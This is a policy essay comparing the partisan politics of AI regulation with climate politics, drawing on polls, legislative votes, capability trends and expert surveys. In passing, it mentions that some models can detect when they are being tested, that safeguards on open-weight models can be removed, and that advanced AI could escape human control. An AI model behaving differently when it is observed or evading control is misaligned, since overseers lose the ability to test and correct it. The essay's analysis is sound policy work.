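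Colorado passed two AI laws in consecutive years after hearing from very different witnesses. The 2021 bill aimed to keep insurers' algorithms from discriminating. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for major exemptions, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. The 2022 bill paused new purchases of facial recognition systems by police and public schools. Six academics supported it and two industry witnesses opposed it. Some Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted for this one, although it was the stronger regulation.

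The facial recognition bill also illustrates the fourth trigger, issue placement. A *policy subsystem* is political scientists' term for the officials, lobbyists and experts who deal with a subject such as insurance or policing, along with their usual ways of thinking about it. AI didn't have its own subsystem yet, so a bill's supporters could choose which existing subsystem to attach it to. Jacobson and her coauthors call this *subsystem shopping*. A bill about police alone would have started the familiar argument over crime, but this one covered schools too. In Idaho, a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) described a lawsuit over an algorithm the state had used for Medicaid decisions. The testimony helped turn a bill about criminal justice into one about how the government uses software.

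The Idaho bill also benefited from the support of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, which helped write it. Those companies lose business when courts release defendants without bail, which the software could encourage. Republican legislators gave much more weight to private companies' views than Democrats did, so an industry that AI threatens may be able to win Republican votes for regulation. But that industry will be protecting its own business and may have no interest in wider rules.

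None of the four cases was about a catastrophe. If the four triggers work as described, AI risk starts with an advantage, since neither party has an old position on machines that escape human control. The usual remedies are harder to build support for, because licenses, mandatory audits and a new federal agency all need the kind of formal regulation and government capacity that divided legislators in 2021.

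### Whether the bipartisan opening has narrowed

Jacobson and colleagues conclude that the opportunity for bipartisan laws narrowed as AI became tied to issues the parties already fought over, companies coordinated their lobbying more, and legislators moved from mild rules to stronger ones. They suspect that some early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may have accepted a notification rule because it implied that using AI was fine, and Democrats because they hoped to pass something stronger later. Senators had similarly conflicting reasons for approving the 1992 climate treaty.

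Their own evidence for a narrowing over time is thin. Illinois became more divided between 2019 and 2021, but Colorado became less divided between 2021 and 2022. Their survey and case studies stop in 2022, so for later years they rely on others' opinion polls and on changes in federal policy, such as Vice President JD Vance telling a 2025 summit in Paris that he had come to discuss "AI opportunity," not AI safety. They also studied only bills that passed, so bills that died in party fights are missing.

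### How worried each party's voters are

Polls on AI measure at least three things that headline writers often mix up: how worried people are, whether they want regulation, and which party they trust to handle AI. A voter can fear AI and want strict rules but trust neither party to write them.

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. Pew Research Center (2025) has asked Americans for several years whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share of Democrats who were more concerned rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in 2025. The Republican share fell from 59 percent in 2023 to 50 percent in 2025. Republicans were thus 13 points more likely than Democrats to be concerned in 2023, and 1 point less likely in 2025.

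The table below starts with Pew's 2025 result. The four later polls, all from 2026, found more worry among Democrats. The figures are from Pew; YouGov (2026); Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026); YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026); and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

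| Poll | What people said | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | 1 point |
| Economist/YouGov, May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
| Economist/YouGov, September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
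| Navigator, October 2026 | More anxious than hopeful about AI | 46% | 34% | 12 points |

The last column alone can't establish that a party split opened in about a year, because the questions differ and "very serious" is a much higher bar than "too quickly". The first YouGov poll and the AP-NORC poll are the closest match, since both asked about speed. The party gap was 17 points wider in the AP-NORC poll, mainly because fewer Republicans said AI was moving too fast. Two pollsters with different samples can disagree by several points in the same week, though probably not by 17.

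President Trump may have given Republican voters a party cue in between. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that leaders of AI companies had begun calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and that Trump rejected the idea because he thought China would gain an advantage. The cue was clear, but nobody can say whether it changed Republican voters' views until a pollster repeats the same question.

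### How many want regulation

Majorities of both parties want more regulation. The table also includes figures from a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reported in ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*, and from an AI Policy Institute poll, reported in Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* The Reuters/Ipsos party figures are from a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

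| Poll | What people said | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | The government has done too little about AI | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
| AI Policy Institute, mid-2026 | Support a "formal review process" before the most advanced models can be widely released | 76% | 64% | 12 points |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | Support stricter government regulation of AI | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
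| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | Support limits on building data centers | 69% | 43% | 26 points |
| Navigator, October 2026 | Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | 13 points |

The widest partisan gap is over data centers, even though voters in both Republican and Democratic areas have fought them locally. Poll respondents can support regulation in general without giving anything up, and their support may shrink when a specific law has drawbacks and opponents. People who favor "more regulation" can also mean different things, such as protecting children from chatbots or licensing the largest models.

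The party gap on AI was 24 points when respondents were asked whether the government had done too little about it, and 65 points when they were asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump on it. ScienceBlog mixed up these two questions when it wrote that the gap on AI regulation "shrinks to almost nothing", compared with 65 to 76 points on other issues. Those larger figures come from the question about Harris and Trump.

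Climate change is a fairer comparison. In Pew's 2026 poll, the partisan gap over whether the federal government should do more about climate change was 56 points, more than twice the gap on Annenberg's similar question about AI. Most Republicans want the government to do more about AI, but fewer than a third want it to do more about climate change.

Modest party gaps among voters are less reassuring than they sound, because legislators can be far more divided. Voters' party gaps on AI today are about as large as the gap from 2001 to 2006 over whether global warming had begun, and by then the Senate had already split along party lines over the McCain-Lieberman bill.

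In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, China, Germany and India, to look for a left-right divide (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They asked how far people agreed "that AI requires regulation", then had them choose between pairs of invented proposals. The proposals differed in whether they aimed for safety or innovation, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal when it aimed for safety rather than innovation. Left-right ideology had no effect on support for regulation or on the choice between proposals.

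The study pooled its seven countries for that result, and only 2,012 of the respondents were American. Pooling the countries in the 2016 survey of climate doubt would have hidden its most important finding, that the United States was the exception. So the seven-country study shows that conservatives in general don't dislike AI regulation, but it is weak evidence about Republicans.

### Extinction, China and the competition from climate

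Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 percent of Americans are concerned about a potential threat to human survival from AI, though they worry more about people using AI to harm others. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a Politico poll in which 63 percent said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. Trump's voters were particularly keen to stay ahead of countries such as China.

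In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. The parties differed more on other priorities. Republicans were more likely to place that much importance on economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats were more likely to place it on limiting environmental harm.

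Poll results therefore depend heavily on wording. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in September, in which 73 percent of Republicans and 80 percent of Democrats chose safety over innovation as their priority for AI. The question didn't mention China. Pollsters can show a consensus on AI by asking about safety, or a divide by asking about China. Senators will hear both arguments in any real debate. Worry about China also helped unite the Senate against the Kyoto treaty in 1997.

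Concern about climate has also led some people to reject warnings about AI. Survey researchers asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction from AI, then sorted the written explanations of the 342 who didn't. The most common reason, given by 36 percent, was that other problems were more important, and climate change came up especially often. Only 23 percent said that AI wouldn't cause extinction. Among younger people, 43 percent said that other problems mattered more, compared with 28 percent of older people.

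These objectors numbered only about 123 (36 percent of 342), or 11 percent of everyone surveyed, and only some of them mentioned climate. The statement also made the comparison easy to draw, because it named pandemics and nuclear war but not climate. People may have disliked it for other reasons and thought of this one when asked.

Still, it suggests that advocates could lose people on the left by comparing AI with other dangers, and put off people on the right by naming climate change. Democrats are now the more worried party, so competition from climate change doesn't seem to have kept them from worrying about AI since then. Concern about the environment may have given some of them a reason to oppose AI, because of the power data centers use.

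### Which party voters trust on AI

Polls in September 2026 produced conflicting results on which party had the advantage on AI. Axios reported that a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* described a "significant advantage" for Democrats. Rasmussen also found that 64 percent of likely voters preferred that the government regulate AI rather than stay out of the way and let the free market decide.

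The AP-NORC poll helps explain why such polls can conflict. It found that 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, a tie given the margin of error. Another 39 percent trusted neither party, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Because fewer than half of adults picked a party, small differences in wording could decide who comes out ahead if a pollster pushes the rest to choose. Even among Democrats and Republicans, only about half said their own party was better equipped to deal with AI, Ortutay and Sanders reported.

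Republican voters haven't fully followed Trump on AI either. In *Trump and AI*, 77 percent of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI policy, and 42 percent weren't sure. Among Democrats, 4 percent approved. 商傳媒 reports that a third of Republicans told Reuters/Ipsos his administration wasn't taking AI's risks seriously enough.

Trust in the government tends to depend on who is in office. In a Pew survey from March 2025, two months after Trump replaced Biden, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, Mahoning Matters reported. A Republican can trust the government on AI because Trump runs it and still want stricter rules.

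All this could change as AI becomes more important to voters. In December 2025, only 7 percent of Americans put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress, according to Navigator Research. That share rose to 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October, about the same as for crime or taxes but well below the 61 percent for inflation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI, said that AI wasn't most Americans' main concern and shouldn't be.

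Kyle Saunders, a political scientist, expects voters to fit AI into divisions they already have. In *AIPolitics 19*, he distinguishes voters from donors, staff and policy experts, among whom AI cuts across party lines. For example, Bernie Sanders and the technology investor Reid Hoffman were on the same side in the 2024 election but are far apart on AI, while Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's ally on the far right, both want the federal government to act. Saunders finds that Democratic voters have already turned against AI. In the spring of 2026, about 20 percent viewed it favorably and 56 percent unfavorably, while Republicans were evenly divided at 33 percent each.

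He thinks some of this is dislike of people associated with AI, such as Elon Musk and Peter Thiel. He also suggests that AI makes a college degree feel less valuable, which hurts a party with so many graduates. He admits this explanation has a problem, because younger Democrats, whose degrees are probably the most exposed, like AI slightly more than older ones do.

Saunders describes two events that could turn these attitudes into a broad split. Unemployment could rise by about two points with AI clearly to blame, which would mostly stir up Democrats. Or anger over electricity bills and data centers could keep spreading in rural, Republican areas, where it has been strongest. Voters in Festus, Missouri, have already voted out half their city council over a data center. The economist Arnold Kling predicted that anyone who praises AI at the 2028 Democratic convention will be booed out of the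 hall, which will be easier to check.

### Votes and sponsors

Legislators' votes on AI have been less partisan than their votes on climate, but most of the evidence comes from early or unusual fights. In May 2025, the House passed Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year ban on state AI laws, by 215–214 with no Democratic votes. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she hadn't known about the ban and would have voted against the bill. On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it.

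The vote is about as hard to interpret as the 95–0 vote on Kyoto. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove the ban, wanted to protect state laws for musicians and for children online. Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to drop it after his compromise with Blackburn collapsed and the ban was clearly going to lose. The senators were deciding who could regulate AI, so they could vote to protect the states' authority without supporting any particular rule. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

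Votes on the state bills were mixed. California's Senate passed SB 1047, the bill on the largest AI models, 32–1 in May 2024. After the industry campaigned against it, nine senators, most of them Republicans, voted against the final version in August. Most of the opposition to SB 53, a narrower bill that became law in 2025, also came from Republicans.

New York's RAISE Act had more Republican support. It passed the state Senate in June 2025 with one vote against it. In the Assembly, Democrats backed it unanimously and Republicans split almost evenly. That is a party gap of roughly 50 points, compared with 78 on the Waxman-Markey climate bill. The two chambers voted on the same bill in the same month, so Republican legislators had no single obvious position to take.

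Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2025 to make developers submit their most advanced models for federal testing. More recent proposals have come mostly from Democrats. In early December 2026, Transformer described three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. Two came from Democrats, Representative Lori Trahan and Senator Adam Schiff, and the third was a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Democrats have just won control of Congress, so they may soon be able to bring such a bill to a vote. They would still need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster or a veto, and one Republican sponsor may not bring in others, just as John McCain won over very few of his fellow Republicans when he sponsored the 2003 climate bill.

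## Where the two problems differ

Climate campaigners could be patient partly because the planet warms slowly, but AI is changing much faster. The two problems differ in at least seven ways that matter for politics. The table shows how each difference affects the lessons strategists might take from climate politics.

| How AI differs | It weakens the lesson that | It leaves standing the lesson that | It strengthens the lesson that |
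| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It changes much faster | Patient work over decades pays off | The next president can reverse a policy | An agency with existing authority can act without a new vote |
| Experts disagree about the danger | Scientists can campaign on their consensus | Scientific information moves few voters | Opponents need only doubt to delay a rule |
| A few companies build it | Billions of people have to change their habits | A threatened industry organizes early | Governments can restrict a product that few companies make |
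| Its makers promise enormous benefits | A clean substitute eventually wins on price | Opponents can fight a rule without denying the danger | Restraint is harder to keep up than a cheap alternative |
| Americans fear losing a race to China | One country can act first and let others follow | A rival can later become useful | Senators resist limits that don't bind China |
| An incident may be sudden and easy to trace | Disasters change little | Attention fades unless someone keeps up the pressure | Campaigners need proposals ready in advance |
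| Early rules would cost ordinary people little | Voters turn against the expense | Companies will still warn about lost jobs | Costs that voters don't notice last longer |

### How fast AI changes

METR measures AI models by their *time horizon*, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. Congressional elections are 24 months apart, so if that pace holds:

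24 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 6.7 doublings

2^6.7 ≈ 100

The best public models can now do some tasks that take a person 27 hours. A hundredfold increase by the 2028 election would bring that to 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. At the rate Exxon's scientists projected, the planet will warm by about 0.04 degrees Celsius over the same two years.

The result is sensitive to the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, which changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Including earlier years changes it more. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cited an average doubling time of seven months since 2019.

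| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Increase in task length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.24 months (10% shorter) | 7.4 | about 170-fold |
| 3.6 months | 6.7 | about 100-fold |
| 3.96 months (10% longer) | 6.1 | about 67-fold |
| 7 months | 3.4 | about 11-fold |

A model that can do tasks 100 times as long isn't 100 times as capable, or as dangerous. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

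Benchmarks may also overstate what the models can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared an extrapolated benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, at 80 percent reliability, with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes (133 times shorter), and Google's was about 9 minutes (177 times shorter). OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than predicted in the charts.

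However, METR found in another assessment that AI capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (described in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the speedup. If so, the doubling time could keep shrinking.

Strategists can draw opposite conclusions from these differences. If AI could become dangerous within a few years, quiet work may not finish in time. The commenter who brought up mercury in 2013 was planning for thirty years, and Congress took 34 years after Hansen's testimony to pass a major climate law. In 2023, *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* recommended a "long game" on the assumption that society could cope with the next few years of disruption and that the really serious risks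 would come later. It also conceded that AI would probably move faster than climate change and that regulation would have to slow AI down if safety work couldn't keep up.

The other conclusion is that nobody would have time to repair a partisan split. After the cap-and-trade bill failed in 2010, Democrats waited 12 years for another chance, while the planet warmed by roughly a quarter of a degree. In 12 years, AI's time horizon would double about 20 times, even at the slower pace of one doubling every seven months. An extrapolation that long is unreliable, but AI companies could clearly build a great deal while advocates of regulation waited to win back Congress.

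The speed of AI development is mainly a reason not to wait for a better moment. It doesn't settle whether to work quietly or seek publicity, because either approach could run out of time. It does make broad legal authority, like the EPA's over mercury, more valuable, because an AI regulator would need to revise its rules far more often than Congress passes laws. But a president who dislikes the rules can use the same authority to loosen them.

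### Whether experts agree

Hansen could tell the Senate that he was 99 percent confident the world was warming. No AI researcher, and no one summarizing the field, can honestly claim similar confidence about extinction.

The IPCC's confidence grew over several decades. It wrote in 1995 that the evidence suggested a "discernible" human influence on the climate, in 2001 that people had "likely" caused most of the recent warming, and in 2007 that this was "very likely". In 2021 it called human influence "unequivocal". Government delegates approve its summaries line by line, which makes them slow to write but hard for governments to disown.

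The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest equivalent for AI. Governments commissioned it at a 2023 summit in Britain, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Over 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of its advisory panel. The countries listed include China but not the United States. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the report contains no policy recommendations.

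Bengio and colleagues report that expert opinion "varies greatly" on *loss of control*, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can't easily regain it. Some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the danger. The report also dates quickly, because it used evidence published before December 2025 and AI's time horizon has grown about tenfold since then if METR's latest pace has held.

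Surveys of individual researchers show the same spread. The largest, from 2023, included 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the results for one version of that survey's extinction question, and also surveyed the audience at a Harvard event. AI Impacts' *FAQ* said in October 2025 that results from a 2024 round were "coming soon". Two more recent projects asked about catastrophe more broadly. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to estimate risks over several rounds and showed them one another's answers between rounds.

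| Who answered | Question or statement | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 111 AI experts (Field) | Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |
| The same 111 experts | Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% agreed |
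| 272 AI experts (Saeri and colleagues) | Chance that dangerous AI capabilities cause a catastrophe within five years, without new safeguards | Mean 21.5% |

In the first row, the mean is three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. The percentages in the second and third rows add up to 120, so at least a fifth of the experts in Field's survey must have agreed with both statements. Campaigners on either side could quote that survey accurately.

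The 21.5 percent is less alarming than it sounds because the experts' definition of a catastrophe included financial losses above $100 billion. A bad hurricane can cause losses that large, so the threshold is much lower than extinction. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe above 10 percent for 18 of the 24 AI risks they considered.

Disagreement among experts matters because most people can't evaluate the arguments and have to rely on experts' conclusions. If nine of ten doctors tell a patient that a lump is dangerous, the patient doesn't need to understand the biopsy. If the typical doctor instead says there is a 5 percent chance that the lump will be fatal, surgery may still be sensible, but the patient has to weigh a small chance of death against the burden of surgery. A relative who dislikes hospitals can also truthfully say that most doctors expect the patient to live.

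Opponents of climate policy had to manufacture doubt about the science, and reporters who gave that doubt equal time misled their readers. AI researchers do disagree about the risk, so a reporter who quotes one worried researcher and one unworried one gives a fairly accurate picture.

The disagreement also follows professional lines, which makes it easy to attack. Field asked experts to rate, on a five-point scale, the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated. AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with basic AI safety ideas. Field suggests that better explanations might persuade them, but people who find the danger implausible may not read about it. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, and only 10 percent of the experts responded to Field's emails.

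AI experts are also less independent of the industry than climate scientists were. Academics and public research networks led climate science, and the oil companies' own scientists mostly agreed with them in private, whereas AI companies employ many of the people who know most about advanced AI. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. But academics were more skeptical than researchers at the leading companies that this automation would lead to explosive growth, so someone who looks for an independent opinion will tend to find a calmer one.

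The lack of a similar consensus on AI risk may hurt campaigners less than it seems, because consensus didn't do much for climate policy. Between 2001 and 2007, the IPCC went from calling it "likely" to calling it "very likely" that humans had caused most of the recent warming, yet the gap between Republicans and Democrats over whether warming had begun more than doubled. AI researchers do seem to agree on a narrower claim, that people in their field should take catastrophe seriously. That claim is harder to turn into a slogan, but a scientist can make it without exaggerating.

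### A few builders and no cheap substitute

Billions of people burn fossil fuels, while only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI. *Notes from the other existential risk* says that only "a dozen or two states" matter for now, and that this might make AI the easier problem. High costs keep the number of developers small. Bengio and colleagues estimated that developing a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and projected that the largest training runs would cost over $1 billion by 2027.

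The market for AI looks more like the market for CFCs than the market for coal. But DuPont accepted limits on CFCs when it had substitutes to sell at much higher prices. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* expressed doubt that safe AI would ever beat unsafe AI on economic grounds, as solar power came to beat coal, and suggested nuclear nonproliferation as a better model. Customers will pay for an AI that doesn't delete their files, but they have much less reason to pay extra to protect strangers from an unlikely disaster.

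The number of builders may not stay small, either. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. Researchers at GovAI, quoted in *Notes from the other existential risk*, argue that controlling developers gets harder as their number grows, so society should also prepare to live with advanced AI. Climate campaigners resisted the equivalent advice, to prepare for a changed climate, for years. Gore called faith in adaptation "a kind of laziness" in 1992 but had changed his mind by 2008.

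AI companies promise medical breakthroughs, which makes restraint harder to defend. The same essay points out that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. But people already depended on gasoline and cheap electricity when climate campaigners asked them to accept limits, while most of AI's largest benefits are still in the future. People usually fight harder to keep what they have than to get something new. This gives campaigners for limits on AI an advantage, though it is shrinking as more people rely on AI at work.

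AI policy looks easiest on cost. *To Address AI Risks* estimated that climate policy would require many trillions of dollars of new equipment, and suggested that the dollar cost of AI safety measures would be trivial in comparison. Dahlgren quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, who used to think the problem needed a brilliant insight. He now thinks developers could probably remove much of the danger by doing about 40 things, none of which seems especially hard.

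Testing and security rules would mostly cost AI companies money, so they resemble Canada's carbon price for industry, which the country kept after ending its tax on fuel. A long pause, by contrast, would deprive the public of any medicines and economic growth that AI would otherwise have produced, and the companies would make sure that voters heard about it.

### China

China appears in both debates, but the incentives differ. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone else, so each country is tempted to let others do the work. Byrd made this complaint about Kyoto. A country that restrains its AI companies may also worry that a rival will gain a permanent military or economic advantage. American manufacturers could lose some business if China ignored Kyoto, but few senators thought China could come to dominate the United States that way.

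"China won't stop" is a stronger objection to AI limits than it was to climate limits, at least for people who think the main danger is losing the race to China. People who think AI could escape human control have less reason to race, as Grace's game showed, because a disaster would kill the same people whichever country caused it.

Verification is also difficult for AI. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air, and both governments would accept the reading. Scientists have no comparable instrument for dangerous AI capabilities, and Bengio and colleagues report that some models can now detect when someone is testing them.

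China's climate record gives a little hope for its behavior on AI. China contributed to the collapse of the 2009 Copenhagen climate talks but later became the largest builder of clean energy. *Notes from the other existential risk* cites early signs of constructive behavior, such as attention to safety in China's revised AI governance framework. It also counts China's support for open-weight models as a good sign, though anyone worried about being unable to recall a dangerous model would disagree. But China built solar panels because it profited from them, and it has no similar commercial reason to slow down its AI companies.

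### After a disaster

Climate change harms people through events that would sometimes happen anyway. This may be one reason Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 had so little political effect. An AI disaster could be easier to trace to a particular model and company, which would give legislators someone to question and a specific failure to prohibit.

The ozone hole is the best precedent for an incident that influenced policy. It was sudden and easy to picture, and governments signed a treaty two years after its discovery. But diplomats were already working on ozone, and few companies had to change.

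The public response to a hack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, was more like the response to a climate disaster. Many people took the hack as a warning about autonomous AI. According to *Notes from the other existential risk*, others replied that it had been a test with the guardrails deliberately switched off, and reporters moved on. Even when everyone knows which company was involved, people can still argue about what an incident means.

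Campaigners also can't count on a disaster arriving in time. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey on the chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put it at 62 percent, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predicting events) at 70 percent. If that risk were spread evenly over the years, the chance of such an event in any two-year Congress would be only 8 or 9 percent. This is a rough estimate, since the forecasters may well expect the risk to change over time.

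A disaster could also happen after the parties have taken sides. Brulle and his colleagues found that, over one decade, party leaders affected national concern about climate but extreme weather did not. Voters who already think of AI regulation as a Democratic cause may see an incident mainly as an argument for Democrats. The worst incident, a true loss of control, would be no use as a warning because there might be no one in a position to pass a law afterward.

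### Whether the weak party divide will last

Ten years after Hansen's testimony, Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to say that warming had begun. AI has been a major public issue only since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the two parties' voters already differ by between 5 and 26 points, depending on the question. So AI's fairly modest party gap is no evidence that the issue will stay bipartisan. If anything, AI is more partisan than climate was at the same stage, partly because Americans in the 1990s were less divided in general.

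Some features of AI could keep the parties from settling on opposite sides. The companies disagree among themselves about regulation, and the critics include both Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon. Leaders also can't easily tell yet which side will suit their voters, whereas by 1997 every senator from a coal state knew whom carbon limits would hurt. Dahlgren thinks the most striking difference is how little anyone understands AI's effects, starting with those on the labor market. A senator who doesn't know whether AI will put nurses, accountants or truck drivers out of work can't be sure which group to defend.

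That uncertainty is probably temporary, because it will shrink as the effects appear. The parties' disagreement over climate became obvious only once senators had to vote on limits, and Congress hasn't yet held a comparable vote on AI. A roll-call vote on binding rules for the most advanced models would be much better evidence of where the parties stand than another poll.

### The case for dropping the comparison

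Because the two problems differ in so many ways, some people would rather stop using climate as a guide. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Analysis of key AI analogies*, compares AI with seven things, including electricity, nuclear fission and an alien civilization, and argues that no precedent closely matches AI across the 50 or more features relevant to governing it. Someone who relies on one analogy tends to notice what fits and overlook the rest. With climate, for instance, they might overlook that climate plans extend to 2100, while national AI strategies typically cover about ten years.

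Comparing AI risk to climate change can also put off a Republican audience. A comparison to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, might work better. That research also involves a laboratory that promises benefits while creating the danger itself. But this objection applies to speeches, and strategists could still study climate politics in private.

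The best reason to keep studying climate politics is that party cues seem to influence voters whatever the subject. Voters can't check an AI safety test or a climate model themselves, so they are likely to follow their party on both, as people did in Van Boven and his colleagues' carbon tax experiment. The parties in Congress also divided about as widely over mercury as over carbon, although the remedy for mercury was affordable.

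The issue itself still affects whether leaders divide. Many Republican senators voted for both the ozone treaty and the later limits on HFCs, which American chemical companies supported. Cost, competition with China and the number of companies involved can change what a senator gains by taking a side on AI, but they probably affect how voters respond much less once senators have taken sides.
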